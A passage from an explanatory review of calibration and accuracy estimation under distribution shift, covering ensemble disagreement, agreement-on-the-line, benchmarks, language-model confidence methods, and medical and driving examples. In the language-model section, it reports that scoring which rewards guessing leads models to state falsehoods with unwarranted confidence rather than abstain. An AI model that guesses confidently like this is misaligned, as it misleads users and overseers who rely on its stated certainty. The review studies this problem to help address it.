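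Kirsch and Gal also argue that the theorem is less deep than it looks. The average disagreement is just the error rate that the group's votes predict. If 80% of networks choose class 1 and 20% choose class 2, and one treats those votes as the true chances, a randomly chosen network should be wrong 32% of the time. The calibration condition requires the share of votes for the true label to have the same distribution as the share of votes for a label drawn at random from the votes. The two shares therefore have the same average, and the theorem follows in a line or two. By this reasoning, the result also applies to a single network with calibrated softmax probabilities for all classes, as Jiang and colleagues had remarked.

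To test whether calibration can be assumed, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same classes. They started with images on which the networks mostly agreed, and calibration worsened on both datasets as they added more disputed ones. It was worse overall on CINIC-10. The bound on the gap between error and disagreement is therefore loosest on disputed and unfamiliar inputs, where an engineer most needs it.

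But the error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement as more disputed images were added, and the gap between the two levelled off. Kirsch and Gal point out that calibration does not explain this.

The formula for two classes suggests part of an explanation. When the votes are almost evenly split, 2q − 1 is close to zero, so even bad calibration causes only a small gap. If 55% of networks choose class 1 but only 35% of the inputs belong to it, the gap is 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 percentage points. An even split limits the gap less when there are more classes, because the networks may divide their votes evenly between two wrong answers, in which case they disagree half the time but are always wrong.

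### Agreement among many different models

An engineer with many models can use their agreement in another way. In 2022, Baek and colleagues described a pattern they called agreement-on-the-line. When many models' accuracy on the target data is plotted against their accuracy on the source data, the points often lie close to a straight line. When they do, the agreement between pairs of models, plotted the same way, tends to follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require target labels, so the engineer can use it to estimate the line for accuracy, which would otherwise require them.

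For a simplified example, suppose that pairs of models that agree on 90% of source images agree on 70% of target images, and that pairs that agree on 80% of source images agree on 55% of target images. The line through these points is

target agreement = 1.5 × source agreement − 65%

If accuracy follows the same line, a model with a source accuracy of 86% should have a target accuracy of 1.5 × 86% − 65%, or 64%. The method can work even when disagreement on the target data doesn't equal the error, so it can correct for networks that share too many mistakes. It fails if accuracy follows a different line or no line, and unlabelled data can't rule that out.

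Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a method based on this pattern with nine others in *ODP-Bench*, a benchmark of 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets that covers more kinds of natural shift than earlier studies. For each dataset, they measured how well each method ranks the models by accuracy, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed order. They treat a method as effective if its correlation is above 0.7, and the last column of the table shows how many of the ten methods met this threshold.

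| Target data | ATC | Agreement | Difference of confidences | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.884 | 9 |
| ImageNet, severely corrupted (ImageNet-C) | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.556 | 4 |
| ImageNet, new photographs | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.958 | 5 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 0.964 | 0.859 | 0.172 | 4 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.341 | 0 |
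| Tissue images from another hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | −0.506 | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land backgrounds | 0.219 | 0.473 | 0.825 | 1 |
| Faces of blond men | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0.369 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill (CheXpert) | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.752 | 1 |

ATC and agreement were among the best methods overall and did well on corrupted images, which most earlier studies had relied on. On the last three datasets, each a subgroup chosen because models tend to do badly on it, most methods failed. For the X-rays, ATC gave almost no information about which models were better, and the difference of confidences tended to predict lower error rates for the worse ones.

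Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause. Most of the blond people in the collection of faces are women, so a model may learn to use a person's sex as a clue to hair colour and then label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. ATC needs the number of wrong answers above its confidence threshold to match the number of right answers below it, and these mistakes increase only the first number. In the model that Garg and colleagues analysed, by contrast, a misleading background always lowered the classifier's confidence, so ATC could account for the resulting errors.

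The methods might also fail because each of these subgroups contains only one class. To check, Yu and colleagues tested them on each class of PACS separately, since PACS has no such misleading clue linking classes to subgroups. ATC's correlations were between 0.74 and 0.88, so having only one class doesn't by itself make the methods fail.

For the benchmark, Yu and colleagues also measured the class-aggregated calibration error on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and on microscope images of cells from new experiments. Calibration was much worse on the cell images, yet agreement ranked the models better there, with a correlation of 0.979, against 0.926 on the renditions. This fits Kirsch and Gal's finding that disagreement can track errors when calibration is poor.

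Other results suggest that calibration may still help methods that use confidence. On PACS, ATC ranked models more accurately when they had been pretrained without class labels or on images paired with text than when they had learned from labelled images. Yu and colleagues suggest that models pretrained in either of these two ways are less overconfident, but pretraining also changes much else about a model.

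### A good ranking is not a good estimate

A rank correlation measures how well a method's estimates order the models, not how close the estimates are to the true accuracies. Suppose three models have accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, and a method estimates 95%, 85% and 75%. The order is perfect, so the correlation is 1, but every estimate is 15 points too high. If the accuracies are instead 80%, 79% and 78%, and the estimates are 78%, 79% and 80%, the correlation is −1, although no estimate is off by more than 2 points.

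Yu and colleagues chose rank correlation partly because several of their methods return only a score, not an accuracy. Rank correlation is useful to an engineer picking the best of 30 models for a new hospital, but a hospital deciding whether its existing model is safe to use needs an accurate estimate for that model. Rank correlation doesn't measure how large the errors in the estimates are. ATC's estimates could still have been inaccurate on corrupted ImageNet images, where its correlation was 0.933, and the correlation of 0.052 on X-rays doesn't show how far off they were there. The low correlation on X-rays is still a reason for caution, because if a method can't tell good models from bad ones on a kind of data, there is little reason to trust its estimate for any one of them.

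The choice of task can also change which methods look best. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 scores on two tasks, ranking many models on one dataset and following one model's accuracy across many datasets. Its version of the difference of confidences includes the source accuracy, as in the running example, and ranked ImageNet models on sketches with a correlation of 0.955. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, which describes the score as the change in confidence alone, the correlation on sketches was 0.480. The two groups used different models, but leaving out the source accuracy would explain much of the difference. A model that starts at 60% accuracy and loses 5 points of confidence is probably still less accurate than one that starts at 85% and loses 10, even though its confidence fell less.

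Deng and colleagues found that scores based only on confidence miss a common failure. In fog, for example, a classifier might label nearly every image "truck" with high confidence. They therefore also measured how evenly the predictions were spread across the classes. Their best score, the nuclear norm, combines confidence and spread. It is the sum of the singular values of a matrix of softmax probabilities, with one row per image and one column per class. The singular values measure how much the rows vary in different directions. The table below shows the scaled result for four images and two classes.

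| Predictions for the four images | Average confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Two certain to be cars, two certain to be trucks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All certain to be trucks | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| All equally likely to be cars or trucks | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The nuclear norm explained on average 98% of the variation in a single model's accuracy across datasets, compared with 89% for ATC and 86% for average confidence. For ranking models, the average correlations were 0.88 for the nuclear norm, 0.76 for ATC and 0.66 for average confidence. ATC's results depended heavily on the model. On corrupted ImageNet images, it explained 98% of the variation for a DenseNet but only 41% for a ConvNeXt.

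These percentages again don't measure the error of an estimate. The nuclear norm is not an accuracy, so an engineer needs labelled datasets to learn which accuracy corresponds to each value. The nuclear norm also works best when the classes are about equally common in the target data. If nearly all the vehicles on a road are trucks, labelling them all "truck" is mostly correct, but the nuclear norm will be low. Deng and colleagues found that it became less reliable when some classes were much rarer than others, while average confidence and the difference of confidences remained reliable. A hospital where the share of ill patients has changed would therefore need to use the nuclear norm with care.

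### How many labels would do as well

Kirsch and Gal remark that an engineer who has target labels might as well use them to measure the error. A random sample of labelled target images gives an estimate that doesn't depend on calibration or the type of shift, so it is a useful baseline for the methods in this section. If a model's accuracy is a, its measured accuracy on n labelled images has a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)/n), and the estimate's average absolute error is about 0.8 times that.

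If a model's accuracy is between 50% and 80%, estimating it from labelled images would take about 1,600 to 2,500 images to match ATC's average error of 0.80 points on natural ImageNet shifts. It would take about 40 to 60 to match the 5.0 points that Guillory and colleagues achieved with the difference of confidences. On new subtypes of objects, where ATC was off by 18.3 points, six labelled images would give a smaller average error.

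A hospital could therefore begin by having a radiologist label a few dozen randomly chosen scans from the new scanner. If the classifier is right on 30 out of 50, an accuracy estimate of 85% is almost certainly too high, because a classifier that accurate would get 30 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 such samples. A result of 42 out of 50 would fit an accuracy of either 85% or 75%, and the hospital would need several hundred labels to tell the two apart reliably.

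## Confidence in language models

A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so its largest softmax probability is a natural measure of confidence. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a separate softmax for each token. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability that the model would write a particular sentence, not the probability that the sentence is true.

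The probability a language model gives an answer can be a poor measure of its confidence in the underlying claim, partly because the same claim can be phrased in many ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". If a model always names Washington but uses ten equally likely phrasings, each phrasing has a probability of only 0.1. Length also lowers the probability. A sentence of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.12. The probability can instead be too high when a model writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning usually determines the answer, so the answer's tokens have probabilities close to 1 even if the reasoning is wrong.

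Researchers therefore use several other measures of confidence.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Multiply or average the probabilities of the answer's tokens | How likely the model was to write these words | Depends on phrasing and on earlier reasoning |
| P(True) | Show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true" | How plausible the model rates one answer | Often needs examples or recalibration |
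| Stated percentage | Ask the model to write its confidence as a number | Whatever training has taught the model to write there | Usually too high without special training |
| Agreement | Sample many answers and group them by meaning | How consistently the model gives the same answer | Expensive, and misses repeated mistakes |
| Trained probe | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether it is right | What that activity reveals about correctness | May fail on new tasks |

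If seven of ten sampled answers name Paris, however they word it, and three name Lyon, the confidence in Paris, measured by agreement, is 0.7. This is similar to measuring disagreement in an ensemble, except that the samples all come from one model. A wrong answer would get a confidence of 1 if the model gave it all ten times.

### Calibration before and after post-training

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant, first with example conversations and then with methods that reinforce answers people or automatic graders rate highly. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities because it minimises cross-entropy, but much of post-training does not reward them.

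Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer was a single token and phrasing didn't matter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration generally improved with size. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own proposed answer being correct, was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no examples of the task. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

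Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the problem on three sets of questions. They warned that more intensive training might distort confidence in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

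OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the two plots. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was also better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

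Later experiments compared the stages of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested three versions of one model with seven billion parameters, using probabilities for meanings rather than exact words. The base model and a version trained on example conversations were better calibrated than a version also trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Preference training was the only stage that did not use a proper scoring rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the same pattern in four families of small open models. Preference training raised their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by an average of 9.3 percentage points.

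### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models confidently state falsehoods because of both pretraining and the way developers score the models afterwards.

One reason language models make errors is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how often the model will be asked about a fact that never appeared.

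A well-calibrated model can still make these errors. A base model with no information about someone's birthday could give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are calibrated, but any date it writes is almost certain to be wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, stresses that a model can avoid such errors by writing "I don't know".

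The second reason is that most tests discourage this answer. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of scoring, including Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. A developer who trains and selects models to do well on such tests will favour models that guess.

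They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, then

average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 9 points at t = 0.9 and 3 at t = 0.75 (the paper mistakenly gives 2). The proposal applies the cost rule for handing over cases to exam scoring, so a model could use calibrated confidence to decide when to answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) accepts the diagnosis but argues for making calibration a main measure of a model's quality.

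A stated confidence threshold helps only if models follow it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested stated thresholds on four frontier models. According to Moon, these models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored lower than a model that always abstained.

Moon tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters on 1,000 short questions. With the threshold at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average, and on 91% when the prompt also told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were reacting to the wording rather than the threshold.

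The models' poor knowledge of how likely they are to be right doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon recalibrated P(True) with labelled questions and accepted only answers above the threshold, so raising the threshold could never increase the number of answers. However, when the correction was fitted on one collection of trivia questions and used on another, this method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than simply instructing the model to answer or abstain. Like a temperature fitted on clean images, the correction was less reliable on data unlike the data used to fit it.

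These results show that adding a threshold to a test is not enough to make existing models follow it. They don't refute the argument about incentives, since the models had not been trained under the proposed scoring. Moon also trained one model on examples with different thresholds, but it still didn't respond consistently to thresholds missing from its training. *I-CALM* (2026) states payoffs in the prompt without retraining the model. It partly succeeded in changing when models answer, but Moon notes that the models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors.

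### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, usually learn by reinforcement learning with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. This again rewards guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state a confidence q as well, and add a penalty based on the Brier score. With Z = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

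reward = Z − (q − Z)²

Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows the reward for five possible confidences.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's true chance of being right. If that chance is p, the highest average reward is p², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would get at most 0.09 on average.

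The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, the model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, while its best answer, with an honest confidence of 60%, would incur an average penalty of 0.24. Damani and colleagues also show that not every proper scoring rule works. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, the best average reward for the 60% answer would be 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is lower than the reward of 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

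A model with seven billion parameters was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, sometimes with the relevant paragraphs missing. It was then tested on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The table compares its stated confidence with other measures, all taken from a model that learned from correctness alone.

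| Measure of confidence | ECE, similar questions | AUROC, similar questions | ECE, other collections | AUROC, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, correctness reward only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate model trained to predict correctness | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
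| Stated percentage, calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Token probability had the highest AUROC on similar questions but was badly calibrated. The probe was well calibrated on those questions, but its calibration generalized poorly to the other collections. There, the calibration reward gave the best AUROC and the best calibration.

The new reward had little effect on accuracy, which was 62.1% on similar questions, compared with 63.0% for the correctness reward. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The ECE of 0.21 on the other collections is still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled conflicting answers to a question in these collections, the model's confidences in them often added up to more than 1.

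### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, point out that a reasoning model can estimate two different probabilities: before it starts, the probability that it will solve the problem, and afterwards, the probability that the particular answer it wrote is right. CALIBER elicits both estimates and gives each its own target.

During training, the model attempts each problem 32 times. If 24 attempts succeed, the target for the first number is 0.75 on every attempt. The target for the second is 1 on the 24 successful attempts and 0 on the other eight. The reward penalises the squared distance from each target, and adds one point for a right answer and one for the correct format.

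Training on everything at once failed because this type of reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward between attempts at the same problem. All the attempts share one target for the first number, so that part of the reward varied little, and the model soon used only a few values. Finlay and colleagues therefore began by rewarding only the first number and the format.

They trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested the models on new mathematics problems, difficult multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) and questions about obscure facts (SimpleQA). For comparison, they trained simplified versions of earlier methods on the same data. The tables give ECE followed by AUROC, both calculated from the confidence stated after the answer, except for CoCA-lite,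 where the model states its confidence only before answering.

For the 7B model:

| Method and target for confidence | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR: no target | 0.211 / 0.502 | 0.609 / 0.503 | 0.317 / 0.674 | 0.789 / 0.627 |
| RLCR: this answer | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.546 / 0.655 |
| COREA-lite: all attempts | 0.079 / 0.793 | 0.218 / 0.622 | 0.121 / 0.840 | 0.464 / 0.657 |
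| CoCA-lite: all attempts | 0.070 / 0.681 | 0.387 / 0.553 | 0.130 / 0.606 | 0.661 / 0.557 |
| DCPO-lite: half of each | 0.059 / 0.780 | 0.127 / 0.599 | 0.141 / 0.789 | 0.540 / 0.669 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.093 / 0.585 | 0.082 / 0.809 | 0.296 / 0.669 |

For the 30B model:

| Method | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.162 / 0.528 | 0.400 / 0.503 | 0.418 / 0.509 | 0.942 / 0.506 |
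| RLCR | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.130 / 0.618 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.437 / 0.670 |
| COREA-lite | 0.039 / 0.787 | 0.090 / 0.733 | 0.183 / 0.868 | 0.492 / 0.683 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.023 / 0.508 | 0.190 / 0.571 | 0.183 / 0.495 | 0.756 / 0.487 |
| DCPO-lite | 0.027 / 0.811 | 0.100 / 0.697 | 0.119 / 0.839 | 0.374 / 0.599 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 / 0.797 | 0.025 / 0.731 | 0.111 / 0.857 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

CALIBER had the lowest ECE in seven of the eight comparisons, but it was often not the best at ranking answers. On TriviaQA, COREA-lite had the highest AUROC at both model sizes, although its ECE was about 1.5 times CALIBER's. COREA-lite would therefore be better for choosing which answers to check, while CALIBER would probably be better for applying a fixed threshold. On SimpleQA, the 30B version of DCPO-lite was slightly better calibrated than CALIBER but clearly worse at ranking.

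The 30B version of CoCA-lite had an ECE of only 0.023 on mathematics, but its AUROC was close to chance. It gave almost every problem the same confidence, like the classifier in the third section that gave every input a confidence of 0.9.

CALIBER was less accurate on mathematics than ordinary training, by 0.9 points for the 7B model and 1.6 points for the 30B model. Finlay and colleagues chose which stage of each training run to use by its results on the same mathematics test, so every method's mathematics scores may be slightly too high. They did not use the other three collections to make that choice.

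To check whether the targets mattered, they also trained models with the two targets swapped. On the three other collections, the swapped version always had a higher ECE. For the 30B model on GPQA, for example, it was 0.143 instead of 0.025. This supports their explanation, but the training schedules may also have contributed. The paper describes 400 steps of initial training for the swapped version, while the 30B CALIBER model had only 100.

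### What makes a question unfamiliar

It is hard to check whether a question falls outside the training distribution of a language model trained on much of the web, and the check may not tell users what they need to know. A question about an obscure person's birthday is worded like thousands of others, so a detector of unusual text would accept it, although the answer may never have appeared in training. The same detector could reject an oddly worded sum that is easy to solve.

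Unusual wording can cause errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training text and mislead some models. But for arbitrary facts, how often the answer appeared in the training text matters more than how the question is worded. A model's confidence can also depend on what else is in the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question. The predicted probability rose when they added a relevant source to the prompt.

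The closest equivalent to an image from a new class is a multiple-choice question whose listed answers are all wrong. Kadavath and colleagues created such cases by replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even their largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely.

A question can also be unfamiliar to the part of the system that estimates confidence. To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct answers as the target. They then tested P(IK) on other tasks and compared it with a version trained on all of these tasks except school mathematics. The table gives AUROC followed by the Brier score.

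| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on several tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Writing short programs | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia was very good at identifying which questions the model could answer, but its probabilities were much less accurate than those of the version with broader training. On passages, it gave almost every question a low probability, which hurt both ranking and calibration. On school mathematics, it was mostly underconfident, while the version with broader training was overconfident.

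### Predicting accuracy on new questions

CALIBER's results can also be used to test whether average confidence predicts a language model's accuracy on a new set of questions. Finlay and colleagues report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. The next table gives the overall averages, calculated by weighting these two figures by the shares of right and wrong answers. All values are percentages.

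| Questions | 7B accuracy | 7B confidence before | 7B confidence after | 30B accuracy | 30B confidence before | 30B confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78 | 75 | 77 | 82 | 93 | 83 |
| GPQA | 38 | 52 | 43 | 58 | 89 | 59 |
| TriviaQA | 63 | 59 | 71 | 57 | 89 | 68 |
| SimpleQA | 5 | 37 | 35 | 5 | 88 | 45 |

The 30B model's confidence after answering predicted its accuracy on GPQA to within one point, even though it had learned to state confidence only on mathematics. The estimate was 11 points too high on TriviaQA and 40 points too high on SimpleQA. Using the difference of confidences from the previous section would lower the SimpleQA estimate only from 45% to 44%, because the model was overconfident by just one point on mathematics.

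The confidence stated before reasoning was even less useful in the 30B model. It averaged between 88% and 93% on each of the four collections, so a user could hardly have predicted from it that the model would fail on SimpleQA. The 7B model's confidence before reasoning fell from 75% on mathematics to 37% on SimpleQA, which would at least have alerted a user to a problem.

Marking a few answers would reveal the problem on SimpleQA more reliably. A model with 5% accuracy has about a 91% chance of getting at most one of ten randomly chosen questions right. For a model with 45% accuracy, the chance is about 2%.

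With more labels, a user can correct the confidence, but the corrected number may be of little use for judging individual answers. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on tasks that included rating the dominance, or sense of control, that a text conveys. On this task, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.624. A correction that could both shift and rescale the confidence, fitted on 1,000 labelled examples, reduced the ECE to 0.005. Temperature scaling left it at 0.351, because changing the temperature can't move the probability of being right from above 0.5 to below it.

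The other scores suggest that the model was right only about 15% of the time and that the successful correction gave nearly every answer a confidence of about 0.15. The Brier score after this correction was 0.130, close to the roughly 0.128 that a constant confidence of 0.15 would produce.

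## What miscalibration does in medicine, driving and robotics

When a language model is overconfident about obscure facts, it misleads the person reading its answer. In a hospital or a vehicle, other parts of the system may also use a model's confidence, so one wrong estimate can cause several safeguards to fail at once.

### How one score disables several safeguards

Suppose a hospital's image classifier has three safeguards. A radiologist reviews every scan for which the classifier's confidence is 0.9 or less. An alarm goes off if the classifier's average confidence, used as an estimate of its accuracy, falls below 90%. A detector flags a scan as unfamiliar if the classifier's confidence is below 0.5.

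The hospital then installs a new scanner. Of the first 1,000 scans, the classifier gives 900 a confidence of 0.97 and 100 a confidence of 0.60. But it is right on only 82% of the scans at 0.97 and 50% of those at 0.60.

| Safeguard | What the confidences imply | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Review at 0.9 or below | 27 errors among the 900 accepted scans | 162 errors |
| Alarm below 90% estimated accuracy | 93% accuracy, so no alarm | 79% accuracy |
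| Flag below 0.5 | No unfamiliar scans | All 1,000 come from an unfamiliar scanner |

The radiologist sees only 50 of the 212 errors. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 10, the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.9. The hospital expects to pay 3,700 for these scans but actually pays 17,200. Having a radiologist review every scan would have cost 10,000, so the hospital would have done better without the classifier.

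The hospital's three layers of protection all depend on the same confidence, so they could fail together almost as often as any one of them fails alone. If their failures were independent and each layer missed one bad scanner in ten, all three would miss the same scanner only once in a thousand.

Setting the threshold by rank wouldn't help here, because a rule that hands over the least confident 10% of scans would pick the same 100. A temperature fitted on the old scanner's images wouldn't correct the error either. If the old scanner had also produced 900 scans at 0.97 and 100 at 0.60, no method that uses only the confidences could distinguish the two scanners.

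Underconfidence instead leads to unnecessary reviews. Suppose the classifier is right on 97% of the 900 scans but gives them a confidence of 0.80, and is right on 60% of the other 100, matching its confidence. All 1,000 scans then go to a radiologist, at a cost of 10,000 instead of 3,700. The accuracy alarm also goes off because the average confidence is 78%, although the true accuracy is 93%. This doesn't harm patients directly, but radiologists who check 873 correct answers to find 27 wrong ones may start to approve them without looking closely, and staff may learn to ignore the alarm.

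### Tests at new hospitals

Real classifiers can lose their calibration in much the same way. Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, tested three classifiers that decide whether a photograph of the retina shows diabetic eye disease serious enough for a referral. Each combined a pretrained network, left unchanged, with a small classifier trained on 3,662 photographs from a hospital in India. They fitted the temperatures there too, then applied the classifiers and temperatures unchanged to 1,744 photographs from a hospital in France.

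In India, all three classifiers separated patients who needed a referral from those who didn't with an AUROC of about 0.98. After temperature scaling, their ECE was between 0.014 and 0.022. In France, the AUROC fell to 0.92 for the best classifier and to 0.75 and 0.70 for the others, and ECE rose to between 0.086 and 0.149. These differences could hardly have been predicted from the Indian results. The classifier with an AUROC of 0.70 used a network pretrained on retinal images, and the one with an AUROC of 0.75 used a network pretrained on everyday photographs.

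Some of the miscalibration would have been likely even if the images had looked the same. In the Indian collection, 40.6% of photographs showed disease that needed a referral, compared with 26.2% in the French one. If nothing else had changed, a photograph with a 90% chance of showing such disease in India would have had only an 82% chance in France. A change in proportions alone doesn't affect this AUROC, so its fall shows that the images or the link between images and labels changed too.

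Temperature scaling sometimes helps at a new site. *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift* reports that it improved calibration on both internal and external data, more so on the external data. A temperature above 1 can help a model that is even more overconfident at the new site, but the remaining calibration error could still be large.

Adding a second model may give little protection if it fails on the same patients as the first. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma Fail*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) trained three very different networks to outline liver tumours on CT scans of 103 patients, then tested them on 133 patients from other sources. All three failed on the same patients. They missed small tumours in roughly two out of three cases, probably because the training scans contained almost no small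 tumours, while a third of the outside scans had them.

All three networks were poorly calibrated, but their confidence still correlated with the accuracy of their outlines. Kutlu and colleagues therefore suggest using confidence to select cases for a radiologist. This supports the argument that poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful for ranking cases.

However, the study's design made this selection easier. When a network found no tumour, the researchers set its confidence to zero, so that case went to the radiologist first. These cases made up the first 19% of referrals in the larger test set. The rule worked well because every patient in the test had a tumour. In a clinic where most patients have no tumour, it would send nearly every healthy patient's scan to a radiologist.

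### Small racing cars in new conditions

A driving system has to predict whether the vehicle will still be safe a few seconds from now. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) trained networks to estimate the probability of this from camera images alone. They tested the networks on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and Donkey Car, a small physical car that had to stay in its lane.

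Predictions further ahead were less well calibrated. A simple network on the Donkey Car had an ECE of 0.066 when predicting 30 frames ahead and 0.280 when predicting 90 frames ahead. Calibration on labelled data reduced these values to 0.029 and 0.075.

Mao and colleagues also used conformal prediction to put a bound on the remaining error:

1. Sort the predictions into groups with similar confidence.
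2. Draw many random samples from each group.
3. For each sample, measure the gap between the average confidence and the share of safe outcomes.
4. Choose a bound large enough to cover at least 95% of these gaps.

On test data, the bounds covered 96.1% to 98.5% of the errors. The average bound for the Donkey Car was 0.063, so a predicted 0.90 chance of being safe would typically become a range from 0.84 to 0.96. The guarantee applies to the average of a group of similar predictions, not to a single one, and only to data like those used to set the bound.

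The researchers suggest the ranges will widen when the car follows an unfamiliar path, but their procedure fixes the width for each confidence group in advance. If the network is wrongly confident on an unfamiliar path, its prediction will get the same range as a confident prediction on a familiar path.

Some of their systems first forecast what the camera will see and then classify that image as safe or unsafe, but the forecasts can be distorted. For the simulated racing car, the classifier misclassified 0.4% of unsafe images as safe under normal conditions and 52.8% on a set of badly distorted forecasts. Adjusting the classifier to each new image, without labels, reduced the error rate on the distorted set to 7.1%. On the Donkey Car, the same method reduced the rate from 18.3% to 9.2%.

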